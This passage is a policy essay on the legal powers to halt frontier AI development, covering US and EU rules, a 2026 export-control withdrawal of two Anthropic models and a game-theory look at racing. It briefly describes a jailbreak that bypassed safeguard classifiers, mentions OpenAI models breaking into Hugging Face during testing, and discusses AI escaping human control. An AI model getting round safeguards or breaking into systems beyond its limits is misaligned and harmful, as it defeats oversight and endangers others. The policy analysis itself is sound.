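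The rulings did not reopen any reactors, because Parliament had amended the Atomic Energy Act with effect from 6 August 2011, closing the halted reactors permanently and the others by 2022. The Constitutional Court later upheld most of that law. The remaining dispute was over compensation. RWE claimed €235 million. EnBW, another utility, had shut two reactors on 16 and 17 March and claimed €261 million. Energy Transition's *EnBW* (2016) explains that the company had never challenged the order itself. EnBW lost because it had not immediately used every legal means of averting the shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. Under German law, a challenge normally suspends an official order until the court decides.

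The licences probably helped to secure compliance with the halt, even though they did not make it lawful. A reactor operator needs its regulator's approval for repairs, modifications and restarts over several decades, so defying the minister is rarely worth it, even with a good legal case. An AI company would have much less reason to obey an order with an equally weak legal basis.

### What the current rules require

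No federal statute requires a company to tell the government before it starts a frontier training run. Existing rules mostly cover the release of models.

| Rule | Before or during training | At release | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers may ask whether a model under development is covered | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days beforehand | None |
| White House accord | Companies promise to monitor capabilities and alignment | The same promise | None |
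| California's SB 53 | Covers a developer once it begins a run above 10^26 FLOP | Published report on each new model | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Duties to assess and reduce risks | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market |

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline. The version that New York's legislature first passed would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that provision removed in negotiations. Neither state gave its officials the power to stop a training run.

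President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

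The order disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits for developing or releasing models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump gave up little, because the order cites no statute and the courts would quickly have blocked a permit system without one. The disclaimer does not affect powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

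Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The wider release came after the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing by pressure. The liberal think tank worries that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's for political reasons. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

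The administration does not plan to publish the review framework it finished in August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

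The critics have a good case that companies now need informal permission to release a frontier model. But that permission covers only release, so a company waiting for it can keep training its next model. The government could perhaps use the permission as leverage over training, by letting a company know that it would never approve a model trained against the government's wishes. That would be a serious threat to a company that has spent billions on a training run, and it would be hard to challenge because there would be no written order for a court to review.

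The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's current term for AI) is the only federal document that deals directly with training. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

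In December the companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. No date is fixed for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If an auditor found something alarming in the middle of a training run, they would report it to the board committee, and the company would still decide whether to stop.

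### What Brussels can do

The European Union has gone further but does not require a licence. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so a developer may have to notify the European Commission before training ends, and perhaps before it begins. These notifications give the Commission the start of a register.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and tell the developer to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

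These are powers over the European market. The act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale, and it contains no express power to halt a training run, even one inside the EU. The Commission could, however, warn a developer early that it would keep the finished model out of the EU. That might change the plans of a company that expects a large share of its revenue from Europe, but a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research could ignore the warning.

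### Older American statutes

The United States has several broadly worded laws that predate frontier AI. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews them and concludes that even together they could not provide a full licensing system. The government could still use some of them to interfere with a training run.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for securing military supplies, probably comes closest. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 order relied on it to make developers report large training runs, and the Commerce Department was collecting reports within about three months. A president could use it again to rebuild part of the missing register.

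Title I of the same act lets the government put its own contracts ahead of a company's other work and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety requirements, or order other companies to do different work first, which would stop a training run by giving its chips to another job. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and President Biden did not use it even during the pandemic. Critics of Biden's reporting rule said the act was about production, not restriction. According to the memorandum, this is a weak objection to collecting information, but it looks much stronger against a halt. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the act could support even compulsory testing of finished models.

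Section 708 is a less coercive option. It lets the president approve a voluntary agreement among companies and protect them from antitrust suits for carrying it out. The memorandum suggests that the agreement could include a pause, or an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs. Companies give fear of antitrust law as one reason for not coordinating on safety. This protection would remove that fear, but each company would still have to be willing to join.

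The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only when the emergency comes largely from abroad and the transaction involves a foreign country or national. A president could probably use it to stop a foreign customer from renting American chips for a training run, or to make foreign sales of a model conditional on safety tests. The act mostly doesn't cover an American company training on its own chips in Texas, though a determined administration might argue that the company's foreign investors bring it under the act. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

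US export control law can restrict who works on a model inside a laboratory, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export. If the Commerce Department controlled the weights of a model in training, the company would need a licence before many of its foreign engineers could work on them. That would badly disrupt most frontier laboratories without formally halting training. The department can also impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022 for chips bound for China and Russia. But published software and data are generally exempt, so the department has little control over weights that a developer has already posted for anyone to download.

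A more drastic possibility is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. In a declared national emergency, it lets the president close or seize devices that emit certain radio frequencies, which could arguably include data-centre computers. However, the device must be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, a requirement from when planners worried about bombers homing in on radio signals. According to the memorandum, this use is unlikely, and a court would probably find it absurd.

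The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair practices that are likely to injure consumers, and some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. Deleting a model is a harsher remedy than pausing its training. But the commission has to proceed one case at a time, and it has shown little interest in catastrophic risk.

### A lawsuit against the developers

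Private groups are now trying a similar argument under state law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

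An injunction would need no licence or new statute, and it would bind the companies wherever their data centres were. But the plaintiffs carry the burden of proof. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the main harm is a forecast. A 2023 decision of the state's supreme court helps a little by letting an organisation count staff time it diverted to responding to the practice. Even then, a judge may not want to use an injunction to decide a question that Congress is debating. The suit seems more likely to force companies to disclose documents than to stop a training run.

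### Bills that would create the power

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One is a revised FRONTIER Act. The others are the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three.

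The MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, but only for the release of models. A developer would need approval before putting an advanced model on the market, much as it needs informal approval now. This requirement would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. A company could also use an unapproved model internally for months to write code or design the next model.

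The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. More importantly for a halt, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Compute is the most obvious input, so the Center could restrict training itself. The power is designed for pacing, which means deliberately slowing development without stopping it, but a regulator that can cap the size of the next training run could presumably forbid any run larger than the last.

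The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Barnett collects imply that the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of between 5 and about 460 in that time, so any limit written in FLOP today would need revising before it took effect.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban needs no licence to suspend, because the law itself makes the work illegal, but it depends heavily on definitions. The main complaint about this one appears in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban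 Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should at least lead to hearings, but President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

### Constitutional objections to licensing

Companies would certainly challenge a licensing statute, and their most serious argument would rest on the First Amendment. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's demand that he get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the source code that people read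 from the object code that only machines use, and the case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it.

Mark and Scher conclude from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Weights direct a computer's operations, and nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks. This helps the government defend a law aimed at training, which would limit computation rather than publication. A company's lawyers might cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. They could argue that restricting the use of chips, like taxing ink, can suppress speech by burdening what is needed to produce it. The government would answer that Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a compute threshold applies regardless of what a model might output. The government's argument seems stronger,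 although the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

Licensing release is riskier. If courts decided that releasing a model was speech, the government would probably have to meet the standards that the Supreme Court set for film censors in 1965. A censor must decide quickly and prove that the film may be banned, and a court must review the decision promptly. Mark and Scher think a carefully drafted approval system could survive. But it would lose the main advantage of a licence, because the government would again have to prove its case.

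Restrictions on publishing research would face the strictest legal test. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, and a forecast of what a better training method might eventually lead to would probably not be enough. The best precedent for such restrictions is the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear weapons research can be secret from the moment it exists. This matters for Barnett's proposal because it includes limits on research.

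Another objection is that the decision belongs to Congress. The Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance, and in February 2026 it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise the president's tariffs. This is a strong argument against interpreting an old statute to cover AI training, but a much weaker one against a new statute that plainly creates a licence. Mark and Scher see a more practical problem with new legislation, which is that agencies write rules slowly and AI changes quickly.

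A licence also gives a developer rights. The government generally owes the developer notice and a hearing before taking the licence away, though in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state exactly what a developer is entitled to, and from what point in development. Hesse lost its case partly because it had not given the operator a hearing. Compensation is less of a threat in the United States if the halt is short. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property that the government had to pay for. A temporary halt to training would probably be treated similarly, but a permanent ban that left a purpose-built data centre with no profitable use would be a harder case.

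## What happened when Washington cut off two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. No American law requires a licence to offer an AI model to the public, but the department created a licence requirement that day, using laws that Congress wrote for exports of goods and technical information. It lifted the requirement 18 days later.

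### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with smaller AI systems called classifiers checking users' requests and the model's answers and blocking anything that looked like dangerous hacking. A user who got past all the safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

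Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a scramble of about 24 hours between the discovery and the government's order.

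An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the company a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model anywhere or to transfer it to any foreign person, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

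Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The company switched off both models for all customers that night and left its older models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the two models, also lost access.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

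According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had by then promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### How a letter can create a licence requirement

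American export controls cover goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. A company may need a licence because its product is on a control list, or because of who might use the product and for what.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing privately to a single company, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. These "is informed" letters need no draft rule or public comment. The Commerce Department has used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't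 have to approve these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick relied on two powers. One is a regulation about military intelligence, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. The letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so it was likely to refuse.

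The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public knowledge of the models' hacking abilities gave some basis for the worry about hostile intelligence services. However, the law firm found no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on those grounds.

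The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export. If a San Francisco company shows controlled designs to a German engineer in its office, the law treats the designs as exported to Germany. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

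The rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and each mistake could have been an offence. If the order had covered only users abroad, the company could have tried to block foreign internet addresses. But a French citizen in Chicago using an American employer's account looks the same to Anthropic as the American colleagues who share it.

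The same order might not have the same effect again. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic could comply with a similar order by cutting off foreigners and leaving the model running for Americans. The June shutdown depended on a gap in Anthropic's records, so export controls may not be a reliable way to halt a dangerous model altogether.

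### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Users of Fable 5 send text and get text back, but they never receive the model, whose weights stay on servers that Anthropic owns or rents. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control, and export law suits some of them much better than others.

| What the government controls | Whom the control reaches | Fit with export law |
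|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who is sent a copy | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable, because information needed to make or use a controlled item can count as technology |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poor, because BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |

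Lutnick needed the last of these to justify cutting off ordinary users, but his own department's past guidance contradicted it. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives evidently thought BIS lacked the power, because it voted 369 to 22 in January to grant it. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act (described in CM Trade Law 2026), was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

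The government's best reply is probably that a developer can distill a model by sending it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If rivals can copy much of what a model can do by using it, then letting them use it may be a kind of release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model one. This argument is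 strong as a reading of the rule but weaker as a case for policy, since distillation is a practical and common way to build a model.

The theory about dangerous answers would support blocking those answers, but it would support blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's classifiers could not be trusted to catch them. The legal case therefore depended on how serious the Amazon finding was.

The letter's scope was also unclear, because Lutnick wrote about exporting "models" and never clearly mentioned remote use. Gizmodo quoted Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, who thought the letter so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) On that reading, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers and restricted only who handled the weights. The company understandably didn't try this,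 since it risked criminal penalties.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Officials described this one as grave. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, that the company refused, and that the administration then reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

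Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known. The company also said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

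After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. It had set the classifiers to block a good deal of harmless work as a safety margin, and it believed the Amazon researchers had bypassed only that margin. It trained a new classifier anyway, which stopped the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

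Anthropic's account is much better documented than the government's, though most of the documents come from Anthropic itself. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing office examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. On the government's side, Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the testing office. In late July, Rasser still found the technical details unclear and could not tell whether any third party had checked them.

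The order may still have been reasonable when it was issued. Officials had known about the jailbreak for only a few hours and could not easily tell whether it would expose minor flaws or something much worse, and Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people. But they had no standard for deciding when a jailbreak justifies a recall. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

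Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since started drafting a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first of these, which is some reason for a body other than Anthropic to do the scoring.

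### The challenge that no court decided

Within a week, four House members from both parties asked for the legal basis for the controls in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Two of them, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, were working on emergency powers over AI. The members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before an emerging technology is controlled. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

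Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

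Its main argument was that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. A plaintiff in this position has few other arguments, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies.

Legion dropped its case once the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic, which had the strongest claim, never sued over the order. The 2010 injunction against the drilling moratorium came after 25 days. At that pace, a judge in 2026 would have ruled a week after the controls ended. A government with a doubtful legal theory can apparently impose a short halt and lift it before a court rules on the theory.

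### Measured against a physical halt

Five things helped the drilling moratorium: visible harm, permits to suspend, a fixed target, no strong security reason to keep drilling, and idle rigs that anyone could see. No disaster preceded the June order. Nobody had reported an attack using Fable 5, and the government acted on a forecast that someone might carry one out. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a month later, the government did not order anything stopped.

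The amount of harm plainly didn't decide these two cases. One likely reason for the difference is that export controls require a possible export to a foreigner, and an accident inside an American company's test doesn't obviously involve one. Another may be that the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Either way, a government did stop a profitable AI product because of a forecast. But the forecast concerned a specific flaw in one product, and Anthropic could fix it in two weeks, so we can't infer much from it about how officials would treat a warning that frontier AI in general might escape human control.

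The lack of an existing licence did little to slow the government, because the letter created one, but it affected nearly everything else, including how work could resume. The FAA has published procedures for certifying an aircraft and returning it to service, and the drilling companies had written conditions for going back to work. Anthropic had to negotiate the terms of its return with the officials who had shut it down.

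The halt was easier because the models were intangible. Every copy that customers used was on machines controlled by Anthropic or its cloud providers, so one company could withdraw them all in an evening. If Anthropic had published the weights, as some developers do, it could not have recalled them in response to a letter.

It was also easy to see that Anthropic had shut off public access, since any customer could try the models and find them gone. But the order covered only foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using both models inside the company, and no outsider would have known.

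The government's reason for stopping was national security, which is usually a reason to continue. No official seems to have argued in public that keeping Fable 5 available was vital to competing with China. The most capable American models were off the market for less than three weeks, which is a small loss if the laboratories keep developing new ones.

The order did not restrict training at any company, including Anthropic, and companies kept developing models. Anthropic announced another new model, Claude Sonnet 5, in its *Newsroom* at about the time Fable 5 came back. During the cutoff, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models, and the order did not affect its rivals' services. A six-month halt to all frontier training would cost the industry far more and give companies a much stronger reason to fight it.

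Anthropic was also unusually cooperative. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The company had also recently filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation above $900 billion, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. A developer that thought the order unlawful and had less to lose might have read the letter as narrowly as Phillips-Robins did and kept its service running while challenging the order in court.

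The order came closest to affecting development through the deemed-export rule, which barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models until 26 June and from Fable 5 until the order ended. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

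## Does national security argue for halting AI or for continuing?

The United States has ordered some of its largest industrial halts in the name of national security. In January 1918, with supply ships for Europe stuck in harbour for lack of coal, the wartime Fuel Administration closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days, and then on Mondays for several weeks. In February 1942 the War Production Board ended the production of cars for civilians, and Detroit's factories made tanks, trucks and aircraft engines for the next three years. That October the board's Order L-208 closed most American gold mines to get miners to move to copper and other metals the armed forces needed, but fewer moved than the board had hoped. The mine owners sued for compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958.

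Security was the reason for all three halts, each of which freed fuel, materials or labour for the war. Stopping the production of family cars in Detroit gave the enemy no advantage. AI is different because armed forces want the product itself, so stopping frontier training would be more like stopping the production of bombers. A government that ran short of chips in a war might conceivably stop training so that it could run more copies of its existing models. But that halt would end when the shortage did, regardless of how dangerous the next model was.

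### The case for staying ahead

The usual security argument about AI is for continuing. Advanced models can find software flaws, help design weapons and speed up research, so the country with the best models gains military and economic power. An American halt would bind only companies subject to American law. Chinese developers would carry on and overtake them, and the United States might never catch up if AI were improving itself by then.

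In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the president's instinct was right. Some people who want to slow down also accept much of this argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

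Trump's tone on AI risk changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

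The November statements are more consistent than they look. Trump seems to treat the lead over China as a limit on how cautious the country can be. On that view he could accept a slowdown that didn't erase the lead, so it matters a great deal how long the lead is and how fast a halt would shrink it.

The value of a lead also matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it has to last, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

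Bauschard's last question is the hardest for supporters of the race to answer. Their case for the value of a small lead is stronger in cybersecurity, where a few months can decide whether defenders or attackers find a flaw first. OpenAI has used its president Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited time in which frontier AI can help defenders.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

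A government that regards AI as a military asset also wants to use it on its own terms. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. The administration then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it.

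On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to switch from Anthropic to another supplier. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government broke the law when it used powers outside the disputed contract to punish the company for refusing the government's terms and criticising it in public.

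A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate challenge, upheld the Pentagon's label. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label and one judge dissented. The court broadly interpreted a law about security risks in federal purchasing. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon. Together, the two rulings seem to let the military exclude Anthropic from military contracts.

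The dispute was about how the military could use finished models, and nobody tried to stop Anthropic from training new ones. The dispute still bears on the political will for a halt, because a defence department that fights a supplier for fuller use of its models is unlikely to want the next ones delayed.

But the dispute suggests that courts might be sympathetic to a president who declared that a training run endangered national security. Officials can cite security to demand either more AI or less, and the administration also cited it in June, when it made the same company withdraw two models. Judges often defer to the executive on security, and the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's reasoning far more readily than Judge Feldman had accepted Interior Secretary Salazar's in 2010. However, choosing suppliers is much easier to defend in court than stopping a private company's work.

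### The race in numbers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when the race argument works. Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to continue frontier training or halt it. If both halt, each scores 5 points. If both continue, each scores 6, because the benefits of new AI slightly outweigh the drawbacks of racing. If only one continues, it scores 10 and the other scores 0. Each cell below gives A's score and then B's.

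| | B continues | B halts |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | 6, 6 | 10, 0 |
| **A halts** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If B continues, A scores 6 by continuing and 0 by halting. If B halts, A scores 10 by continuing and 5 by halting. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Trust makes no difference, because A would continue even if it knew B would halt.

AI could also escape human control and harm both countries, whoever built it. If such a catastrophe would lower each country's score by 100 points, every percentage point of risk lowers both expected scores by one point. Suppose the risk is 8 percent if one country continues, 10 percent if both do, and zero if both halt.

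| | B continues | B halts |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | −4, −4 | 2, −8 |
| **A halts** | −8, 2 | 5, 5 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B continues, A does better by continuing too (−4 against −8), since halting alone would leave it behind and exposed to most of the risk. If B halts, A does better by halting (5 against 2). Both countries like the joint halt best and neither has a reason to break it, but they lack confidence in each other. With these numbers, A should halt only if it thinks there is at least a 57 percent chance that B will. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, likewise told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

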